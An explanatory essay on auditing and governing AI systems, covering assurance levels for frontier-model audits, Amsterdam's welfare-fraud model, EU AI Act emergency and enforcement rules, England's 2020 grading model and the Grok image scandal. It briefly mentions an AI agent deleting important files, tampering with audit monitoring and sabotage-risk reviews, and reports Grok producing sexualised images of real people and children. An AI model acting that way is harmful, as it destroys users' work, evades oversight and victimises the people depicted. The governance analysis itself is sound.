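Amsterdam could examine its model as closely as it liked because it owned it. A hospital that builds a service on a general-purpose model doesn't have that access, so it has to rely on somebody else's audit. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the companies that develop such models, and much of their proposal concerns how far an outsider can trust the result.

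They want each report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Under scope, auditors should list anything they left out and explain why, for example because the company denied them access. The supermarket's purchasing department would then have known that the test covered only one cut-off.

The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud and large-scale disinformation
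- **Unintended system behaviour**, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes important files
- **Information security**, including theft of a model or of users' data
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. They found that it covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI or did no very serious harm. This only partly supports the list, because the database would never include a harm such as a slow loss of trust in the news.

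The proposal also deliberately leaves out some societal harms. It focuses on risks that people can trace directly to something a company did or failed to do, and isn't designed for "structural risks", such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, or changes to the economy as a whole. The team doesn't object to audits of those risks, but "all four categories covered" doesn't mean that anyone has looked at them.

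Emergent social phenomena also have the least developed standards. According to the team, company policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models only partly cover them, and the main state laws on the most capable models, in California and New York, don't cover them at all. An auditor can check a company's promises about information security in detail but may find few about dependence.

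### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks, with queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably assist novel cyberattacks | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
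| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | The company followed its own release procedure for this model | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no secret training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
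| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody yet knows about | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable general-purpose models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The costs are loose estimates.

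The levels help readers interpret modest conclusions. For example, to judge a finding such as "We found no evidence of danger," readers need to know if the auditors had only three weeks and took most of the company's statements on trust.

### Why the levels suit security better than societal harm

An auditor moves up these levels by seeing more of the company and trusting it less. That makes sense for security, where the worst possibility is that the company is hiding something, such as an unreported training run. Its computers and records would contain evidence of this, or its employees would know about it.

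Evidence of societal harm is often outside the developer's hardware and files. An auditor with unrestricted access to a chatbot company's hardware still can't tell whether lonely users would have been less lonely without the product, or learn from a developer's files which families have stopped applying for welfare.

Amsterdam was unusually open about Smart Check, and Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that the city had adjusted its figures. Even with perfect access and complete proof of the city's honesty, the auditors couldn't have said for certain whether the model was better than caseworkers, because the pilot had no comparison group.

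The higher levels do help in some ways. A company may hold internal research on dependence that it would rather not publish, and an AAL-2 auditor with access to staff and documents has a fair chance of finding it. A multiyear AAL-3 engagement gives auditors time to observe harms that build up too slowly to detect in three weeks of queries.

Auditors of societal harm could also rate how directly they observed the system's effects on people. The lowest grade might mean that they tested only the system, the second that they watched people use it under test conditions, and the third that they examined records of real use. The highest would require a comparison with similar people or places without the system. An audit could then score high for access but low for direct evidence about harm, and readers would know which conclusions to rely on.

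### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these changed materially, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it. Auditors would examine slow-changing things like company governance once or twice a year and review major events like a new release as they happen, while automated tools would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. There is no agreement yet on how big a change should trigger a new review.

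An audit of a decision system should also list conditions about people, for instance that the mix of applicants stays roughly the same and that staff still overrule a certain share of flags. Caseworkers can monitor both with a spreadsheet. Conditions about the software alone would not have protected Amsterdam, where the corrected model passed its bias test on applications from 2021 and 2022 but went wrong on applications from 2023. By then, different people were applying and the city was using the model differently. The proposal does recognise that shifts in users' behaviour can make an audit out of date.

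### What to publish and what to withhold

Under the frontier proposal, the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help criminals, and even the questions in a biological weapons test can contain dangerous information. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest a similar split for public-sector systems, with a meaningful public summary and a confidential annex for real trade secrets.

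An organisation may redact whatever embarrasses it, so the auditors should make the final decision on what the summary contains and list the subjects of any missing passages. For a welfare model, very little needs to be secret. The public version can include the number of people wrongly flagged in each group, the measure of fairness and who chose it, the comparison with the old process, and any objections from the people affected.

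Amsterdam published a great deal, and when Lighthouse Reports asked for code and documents, the city supplied them at once. Other governments had resisted similar requests for a year or more. The GDPR prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first arrangement of its kind that the newsroom knows of.

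The journalists' audit is a good example for other outside audits, with one weakness. The journalists had to trust the city to run their tests properly, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Some figures for the corrected model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. In future audits, an independent auditor could watch the city run the code.

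Published information also becomes outdated. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's online Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model picks out the right applications better than staff do and treats groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. It doesn't mention the pilot's results or why the city stopped. A claimant who looked up the model there would be misled. Whoever keeps such a register should have to add the outcome before marking a system as retired.

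### How affected people can contest the result

A claimant may want to challenge a flag, the decision that follows it, or the city's conclusion that the model is fit for use. Organisations usually provide a way to challenge the decision but forget the other two.

In Smart Check, one employee reviewed each flag, another investigated, and a third made the final decision on the application. These checks could catch mistakes, but they were all internal, so an applicant whose claim eventually succeeded might have gone through a home visit without knowing that a model had prompted it. The Court of Audit recommended telling people personally when the city uses their data in an algorithm. The city agreed to build this into new algorithms and gave itself until the end of 2024 to work out what was possible for existing ones.

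Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to verify that people can get the relevant information, challenge the data and the classification, reach a human responsible for the decision, and obtain a remedy promptly. Auditors can test this by following a few real complaints from start to finish. If the city takes three weeks to answer calls to its phone line and a caller's rent is due in two, it doesn't have a working remedy, even if its written procedures include one.

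Challenging the audit itself is harder. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft report and would record its objections where appropriate, along with the auditors' response. Claimants' organisations should have the same opportunity, because they may spot a false statement that the city has no reason to correct. The published report should also name a contact for new evidence and specify what kind would reopen the audit.

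In Amsterdam, the members of the Participation Council were best placed to use such a right. The council warned of discrimination more than a year before the pilot ended, but its advice was not binding. The city discontinued the council in 2024.

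## Using a system in an emergency before its assessment is finished

Raji and colleagues took the phrase "urgent governance" from environmental studies. They credit both the phrase and the distinction between auditing a system for reliability and auditing it for societal harm to Amanda Lynch and Siri Veland's *Urgency in the Anthropocene* (2018), a book about the politics of climate change.

The citation supports the phrase "urgent governance" better than the distinction between auditing for societal harm and auditing for technical reliability. The book has a chapter called "Urgent Governance", but according to the publisher's summary, it is about how a constant sense of crisis emboldens governments to challenge established law, until some people expect or even demand measures that were once unacceptable, such as authoritarian decision-making. In the abstract of a talk with the same title,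 Lynch and Veland (2018) use "urgent" to mean precipitous. Neither these descriptions nor a New Books Network summary of the book mentions audits or reliability. The distinction is still sound, but Raji and colleagues are the better source for it.

The book's warning about haste applies more to urgent cases, when a decision to use, restrict or stop a system cannot wait for a full assessment. A city has little time the day after a flood for an audit process that Raji and colleagues call "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

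### Four legal ways to start early

Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended AI Act contains three routes for urgent cases. American federal agencies have a fourth under the Executive Office of the President's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

| Route | Who can use it, and why | How long it lasts | If approval is refused or withdrawn |
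|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, Article 46(1):** use before the conformity assessment is finished | A market surveillance authority can authorise it on request, for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets | A limited period, while the assessment continues "without undue delay" | The system has to wait for its assessment or, if it is already in use, loses its authorisation |
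| **EU, Article 46(2):** use before that authorisation | Police and civil protection authorities, for exceptional reasons of public security or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety | Until the authority decides. They must apply during or after the use, without undue delay | They stop at once and discard all results |
| **EU, Article 5:** live facial recognition in public places before authorisation | Police, where national law allows it, to find victims or missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or find suspects in listed serious crimes | Up to 24 hours before they must apply to a court or independent authority | They stop at once and delete all data and results |
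| **US, M-25-21:** waiver of safeguards | An agency's chief AI officer, if a safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | No maximum, but the officer must recertify it every year | The agency must apply the safeguard or stop using the system |

### What Article 46 waives

Article 46 lets a developer postpone the assessment, but the system must still meet the Act's rules for high-risk AI. The authority may authorise the system only if it concludes that the system complies, which is odd because the unfinished assessment was supposed to establish this. The authority will probably have to rely on whatever documents and test results the developer already has.

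The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. If someone does, the Commission consults those involved and decides. A system could therefore be used throughout a two-week emergency before anyone abroad objects.

The emergency route will probably matter most for facial recognition and other biometric systems, whose developers may have to wait for a notified body. The developer of a benefits model assesses its own product, so it doesn't have to wait for an outside assessor. For AI in a product such as a medical device, only the emergency exceptions in that product's own law apply. The rules for Annex III systems don't apply yet, so their developers have no required assessment to postpone.

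A deployer using a system under an emergency authorisation still has to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use, though it may be excused from sending the results to the market surveillance authority. The authority will already know about the system, but not necessarily how each deployer plans to use it. If it authorised a model for a whole country, it might never learn that one city planned to refuse aid automatically while another planned to check every case.

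Deployers can reuse an earlier FRIA in similar cases, so a civil protection agency could assess a flood-response tool in advance and update the details when a flood threatens.

### Police searches with facial recognition

The rules on live facial recognition make such preparation compulsory. Police searching for an abducted child can apply for authorisation up to a day after they start using the system and register it in the EU database later, but they must complete the FRIA first. A force that hasn't already done one can't lawfully use the system right away. This division makes sense because the system's general risks are known in advance and only the facts of the particular search are new.

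The 24-hour limit is weaker than it looks because it applies only to the police's request. Article 5 sets no deadline for the court's answer, so the police may have found the child, or stopped the wrong person, before a judge reads the file. The police are not allowed to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, but being stopped and questioned in the street is unpleasant even when it has no legal consequences.

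Deleting the results after a refusal prevents police from using them again. It may also destroy evidence that a wrongly stopped person would need for a complaint and an auditor would need to count such mistakes. Police must still notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use, which leaves some record.

Police searching recorded footage for a particular suspect have 48 hours to request authorisation. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect if they base it on objective facts directly linked to the crime.

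### Waivers in American federal agencies

M-25-21 requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a chance to appeal. To waive any of them, the chief AI officer must write a justification based on the risks of the particular system. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must keep track of all waivers and report each one to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. The agency publishes a summary of each waiver where the law and government policy permit.

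Requiring one senior person to sign the waiver is a good rule, but nobody outside the agency has to agree. The waiver also doesn't require an emergency, even though it is grouped with emergency powers. A ten-year-old backlog could count as an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, just as a hurricane could.

Pilot projects do not need a waiver to be exempt. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration" and have the officer's certification. The agency must let people opt out when possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length, and Amsterdam's welfare model showed that a pilot can matter a great deal to the people in it.

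Agencies use these powers differently. National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". Langevin (2026) reviewed four other agencies' plans in *Who Governs Government AI?*. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to need no waivers. Langevin lists the existing waivers at the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration as undisclosed.

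Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using systems that lacked them. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about this, several had finished, including NASA and the Department of Labor. A few appeared to have missed the deadline, and some had reclassified systems. Reclassification may be correct, but it lets an agency drop the safeguards without a waiver, so an auditor should read the reasons for it as closely as the reasons for a waiver.

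### England's exam grades in 2020

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had almost five months to prepare its emergency system, and students received the system's grades only four days before the decision to abandon them. The system was a statistical model that few people would now call AI, but it was used to make decisions about a huge number of individuals.

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19, but students still needed grades to move on to university or work. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how schools predicted each student's grade and ranked their students in each subject. In A levels, the usual exams for university entrance, these predictions would have raised the share of the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9%.

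Ofqual's model therefore predicted how many of each grade a school should get in each subject. It used the school's past results, adjusted for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams. The ranking then determined who got which grade. Suppose a class had 20 students, and the model gave it two As and six Bs, while the teachers had predicted five As. The students ranked third, fourth and fifth would each get a B, however well they might have done in an exam. For very small groups, the model gave more weight to the teachers' predictions because no formula could reliably predict the results.

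In April and May, Ofqual tested several models on data from previous years and chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting groups such as ethnic minorities. Excluding schools with very few entries, the model was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested. In July, about three weeks before the results, Ofqual presented the model and an early analysis of its effects on different groups at a public webinar, summarised in its *Reflections on the Summer Symposium* (2020).

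Students got their A-level results on 13 August. Carr (2020) reported in Schools Week that nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% were within one grade of the prediction. Together, these figures mean that more than a third of all grades were exactly one grade lower than predicted. One grade can lose a student a university place, so a measure that treated a one-grade error as a success was badly suited to finding harm.

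The tests also didn't cover the teachers' rankings. Schools submitted these in June, after Ofqual had tested the models, so nobody knew how accurate they would be. With no exams, nobody could check afterwards either.

Carr reported that poorer students' grades had fallen further from the predictions than those of better-off students, but Ofqual found "no evidence" of bias. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that better-off students lost more at A and A*, while poorer students lost more at lower grades. A larger drop doesn't prove bias, because teachers might have been more optimistic about poorer students. But Ofqual couldn't rule bias out by comparing two sets of estimates, and students who had just lost a university place had little reason to assume the model was fair.

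Students who disagreed with their results could take exams in the autumn, when many university courses would already have started. On 17 August the authorities decided to use the teachers' grades instead, as a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

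That reversal was possible within days because schools had already submitted their predictions, but it also brought back the inflated grades that the model was meant to prevent. Ofqual could have learned much of this before results day by running the model on the 2020 predictions, reading the files of students who lost two or more grades, and asking universities how a one-grade drop would affect students.

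### What to do in the first hours and days

Suppose 10,000 households apply to a city for emergency payments after a flood. Staff can decide 500 applications a day, so the last household would wait 20 days. A company offers a model that can approve 80% of applications immediately and send the rest to staff.

If the city switches the model on immediately, staff can deal with the remaining 2,000 applications in four days. If the city instead spends two days checking the model first, staff can decide 1,000 applications by hand in that time. The model then approves 7,200 of the other 9,000, and staff finish the last 1,800 during the sixth day. Most families wait up to two days longer, and the delay matters, but the city still finishes two weeks earlier than it would by hand. Claims that there was no time to test a system are often exaggerated.

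The most useful safeguard, which takes only minutes, is for the city to let the model approve payments but not refuse them. The city may get back some of the money lost to a wrong approval, but a wrong refusal leaves a family without food or a bed.

This also affects how much testing is enough. Suppose staff check a random 100 of the model's 7,200 approvals and find no mistakes. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 216 approvals. In a disaster, a city can accept the risk of that many wrong payments, but it could hardly accept the same risk of wrongful refusals. If only 25 of the 100 approvals were for people who needed an interpreter, that group's error rate could be as high as 11%.

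The legal routes and the English case suggest a reasonable minimum:

| When | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Within hours | Name one official who answers for the decision. Write down what the system will do, whom it affects, why waiting is worse, and what the worst mistake would be. Keep people in charge of any decision that would be hard to reverse. Set an end date |
| Within days, and before acting on the results | Run the system on real cases. Check a random sample, and read the cases where it changes the outcome most. Ask front-line staff and an advice centre whom it will miss. Open a phone line that can correct mistakes the same day |
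| Within weeks | Get an outside body to review the decision. Finish the full assessment, recheck earlier decisions, and publish the errors |
| On the end date | Go back to the old method unless the full assessment supports keeping the system |

If the emergency leaves only hours, the work in the second row has to happen while the system is running. The city should then start with a few hundred applications and expand only after staff have checked them. Once the FRIA duty applies, an EU public body will also need to complete its FRIA before it starts using a high-risk system.

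The outside review should come sooner if a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty. The EU's 24-hour limit is a good model for police, but a month might be fine for a tool that only speeds up payments. The city shouldn't copy the EU rule on discarding results, because if the review finds that the model sent eligible families to the slow queue, the city will need the records to find them and correct the mistake.

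### Stopping exceptions from becoming permanent

A system adopted in an emergency tends to outlast it, even when everyone acts in good faith. The city moves the staff who did the work by hand to other jobs, the company offers a discount on a two-year contract, and nobody wants to be responsible for the next delay. Lynch and Veland's concern about ongoing crisis applies here too, since a city with a permanent housing shortage can describe almost any year as exceptional.

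The legal routes protect against this only partly. Article 46 requires a limited period but doesn't set a maximum. An American waiver can continue for as long as the chief AI officer recertifies it, and the officer who granted it may be reluctant to admit a mistake. It would be better for permission to expire automatically after, say, 30 days. Someone other than the original decision-maker, such as the elected council, should have to approve any extension, based on evidence from the first 30 days rather than just a continuing heavy workload.

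Delay can also do serious harm. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses REACH VET to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Veterans could die if a tool like this were held back for a year to complete an assessment, while the main consequence of flagging a veteran by mistake is an unnecessary call. Langevin contrasts it with a planned trial in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, in which AI would help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. A mistaken flag there could delay treatment a patient needs.

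The case for early use is much stronger for the first kind of system than for the second, but it isn't complete. Langevin also notes that REACH VET explicitly considers race and might flag people inequitably. If it missed many veterans in one group, and clinicians had stopped looking for at-risk patients in other ways, those veterans could be worse off than before. An agency that starts using such a tool early should therefore keep using its existing methods as well.

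Organisations can avoid much of this dilemma by assessing systems before they need them. They can predict that floods will happen and children will go missing, even if they can't predict when. Cancelled exams were harder to foresee. Early in 2020, Ofqual was planning for absent staff and for many students being too ill to sit their papers, not for a summer without exams. Even so, a regulator could have agreed in advance how it would grade students without exams, and asked schools and universities what would go wrong.

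## Stopping a system quickly when harm appears

A city that switches on a flood model early may also have to switch it off quickly. It can do so the same day if it has kept its old method ready and authorised someone to switch back. The law matters more when an organisation doesn't want to stop, or doesn't know that it should.

### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act gives these deadlines, which run from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident:

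| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

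The developer has to report sooner if it establishes earlier that its system caused or probably caused the incident. It can send an incomplete report and fill in the rest later. It must also investigate, but it has to tell the authority before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must tell equality bodies and other rights bodies about any breach of rights.

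Under the AI Act, unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool is a serious incident even if it injures nobody. Makers of medical devices already report injuries under other rules, so the Act adds only breaches of rights to the incidents they must report.

Deaths are much easier to notice than discrimination, though. Finding a breach of discrimination law takes a legal judgment, and someone usually has to compare many decisions to reach it. The supermarket chain that raised its hiring tool's cut-off never made that comparison, so its 15 days would never have started. A developer also has an obvious reason not to conclude that its product broke the law. And the definition leaves out democracy and the rule of law, so damage to them counts only if it comes with one of the listed harms.

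American state laws have some shorter deadlines but cover fewer harms. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws deal with catastrophes, such as mass casualties or a loss of control over a model. Neither would require a company to report that its model discriminates or that people are using it to make sexual images of their classmates.

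### Ordering a fix or a withdrawal

When a national authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The authority pays particular attention to vulnerable groups and works with rights bodies where rights are at risk. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and sets a deadline of at most 15 working days.

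If the company doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the European Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is unlawful, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. For practices that the Act bans, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

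An authority can therefore get a harmful system off its own market about three weeks after finding a breach. But the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first, which is likely to take the longest. For example, an authority that wants to examine a high-risk system's source code must first show that testing and the developer's documents weren't enough.

The procedure covers systems that developers have declared not to be high-risk. Under Article 80, the authority can check that claim and, if it is wrong, order the developer to comply with the high-risk rules. It can also fine a developer who misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

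### When a system complies and still does harm

Article 82 is the Act's clearest recognition that a system can pass every required check and still harm people. It applies when an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". The authority must consult the relevant rights body and then require the company to remove the risk.

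Suppose the developer of the fraud model has tested its data for bias, written good instructions and completed its conformity assessment. The cities that bought the model have trained their caseworkers and assessed the effects on rights. Then a survey shows that thousands of eligible families have stopped claiming benefits because they fear being falsely accused. Nobody has broken the Act, but under Article 82 the authority could still require changes. It could order the cities to keep paying families during investigations, because the article applies to any "relevant operator", which includes deployers.

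An authority can use Article 82 only after an Article 79 evaluation, which it can start only over a risk to health, safety or rights. This limits its power to act on societal harm, which the words "public interest" seem to allow. A system that endangered people's rights and also distorted an election would qualify, but one that only weakened trust in the courts might not. A determined authority could probably still find a right at stake, such as the right to a fair hearing.

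The Commission also reviews every order of this kind and decides whether it is justified. This review protects companies from authorities that invent requirements for products they dislike, but it may also make small authorities reluctant to issue such orders.

### Which of these powers apply now

Articles 73 and 82 cover only high-risk systems. The *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, explains that the July 2026 delay also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk. So in practice, authorities can't use these two articles until December 2027 for Annex III systems, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

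Authorities can already use Article 79 because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. For now, it will mostly be useful against banned practices and breaches of the Act's transparency rules.

### Models and platforms

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

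The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company ignores an order. This should prevent 27 authorities from investigating the same chatbot separately. But if a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

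The Digital Services Act already lets the Commission act faster against very large platforms. Under Article 70, it can order interim measures during an investigation if the matter is urgent because users risk serious damage. The Commission needs only a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would establish a breach unless the company rebuts it.

The same law has a crisis mechanism for extraordinary threats to public security or public health. If national regulators recommend it, the Commission can require platforms to assess how they contribute to the threat and take measures against it, initially for up to three months. The platforms choose the measures. The mechanism suits a war or a pandemic better than a harmful feature on a single platform.

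### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social media platform X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could give Grok a photograph of a real person and tell it to undress them. Grok generated these images, including sexualised images of children, and posted them on X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

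Grok was reliable in the engineering sense because it consistently did what users asked. It might have scored very well on a test of photo editing.

Under the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms, X should have looked for this kind of harm before launch. According to ICTbusiness' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues*, the Commission is investigating whether X did so and submitted a report before introducing Grok's features.

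Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, even if X argues that it is a separate service. No regulator or court has ruled on this yet, but her reading makes sense because the images appeared in X's own feed. X also had a warning when the Commission sent it questions about Grok on 19 September, after the chatbot produced antisemitic posts in mid-2025, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

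An outside auditor who checks only whether a platform supports its statements about the risks it lists can easily miss a feature that the list leaves out. Auditors should therefore start from the product and make their own list of its features.

### How fast regulators moved

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. British law also requires a platform to update its risk assessment before a significant change, so Ofcom is examining much the same question as the Commission.

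Two governments had already gone further by blocking Grok, Indonesia on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Both restored access within a month, after X promised more safeguards. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports that India sent X a formal notice and that French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation.

By 15 January X had announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the restrictions reportedly covered Grok's public replies on X but not the separate Grok assistant. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear.

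The Commission opened its own case on 26 January. An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. The Commission said it might impose interim measures if X did not make "meaningful adjustments", Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X* reports. Opening the case also removed national authorities' power to enforce the Digital Services Act over the same suspected breaches, IT-Online notes, so the speed of enforcement under that law then depended on the Commission.

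On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other on X, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images. Britain's data protection regulator opened an investigation into both X and xAI the same day, because making such images uses people's personal data. Three days later, creating such images or asking someone to create them became a crime in Britain.

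On 17 February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" in which its staff would test X and Grok using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. This is a good way to check a company's claim that it has fixed a problem, because the regulator sees what users see.

The fix was incomplete. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were publicly available. SpaceX, xAI's owner, told investors that the legal risks connected with Grok exceeded €460 million.

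By early December 2026, neither main case had produced a decision, although the Commission's was more than ten months old. On 14 October, Ofcom announced in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it would concentrate on illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, but after X made changes, Ofcom dropped that part of the case for now without ruling on it. It had not issued even a provisional finding on the rest.

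The regulators' letters and threats probably helped bring about X's restrictions within two weeks, though public anger and the blocks in Asia must have helped too. The regulators' formal powers have so far achieved much less. Ofcom says such investigations typically take months, and the Commission can be even slower. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) concerns a case about scam advertisements that began in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Meta can still reply to them.

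### The EU ban on intimate-image systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned two kinds of AI system. One makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other makes child sexual abuse material. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

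The ban covers an app sold for undressing people in images. It also covers a general tool like Grok if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, and the developer lacks adequate safeguards to prevent and correct this misuse. CMS says developers should consider removing such material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, watching for patterns of abuse, and letting people report it.

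The Act requires safeguards to "reliably" prevent the images but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 varied attempts to digitally undress an adult who has consented to the test, and the system refuses every time. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or up to 3,000 images if users made a million similar attempts. The developer therefore also needs to detect and remove any images that get through. Testing for images of children is harder because producing one is a crime in many countries, so the auditor needs legal permission first.

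The ban has gaps. An organisation breaks it by deliberately using a system to make such images, but the Act doesn't apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a teenager uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph, criminal law has to deal with it. An edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini may also fall outside the ban because it arguably shows no intimate parts, though many of January's victims would see little difference.

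Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. For Grok on X, the existing duty to assess risks looks sufficient. But the new ban covers small undressing apps, which could escape that duty.

*xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while plaintiffs in other lawsuits argued that xAI itself was responsible. The ban settles part of this dispute in the EU, where a developer with inadequate safeguards can now be liable even when a user chose to make the image.

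### How much evidence a halt needs

Regulators need different amounts of evidence depending on which power they use:

| Power | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | Sufficient reason to investigate, then a finding that the system breaks the Act |
| AI Act, Article 82 | A finding that a high-risk system endangers people or the public interest although it complies |
| Digital Services Act, interim measures | A prima facie breach, and an urgent risk of serious damage to users |
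| British Online Safety Act, order to block a site | A court's agreement that blocking is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm |

A temporary halt should need less proof than a permanent ban, but how much less depends on the cost of being wrong. Call the probability that the system is doing serious harm *p*, the damage from letting a harmful system run *H*, and the cost of halting a harmless one *C*. Continuing has an expected cost of *pH* and halting one of (1 − *p*)*C*. Halting is therefore better when

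*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

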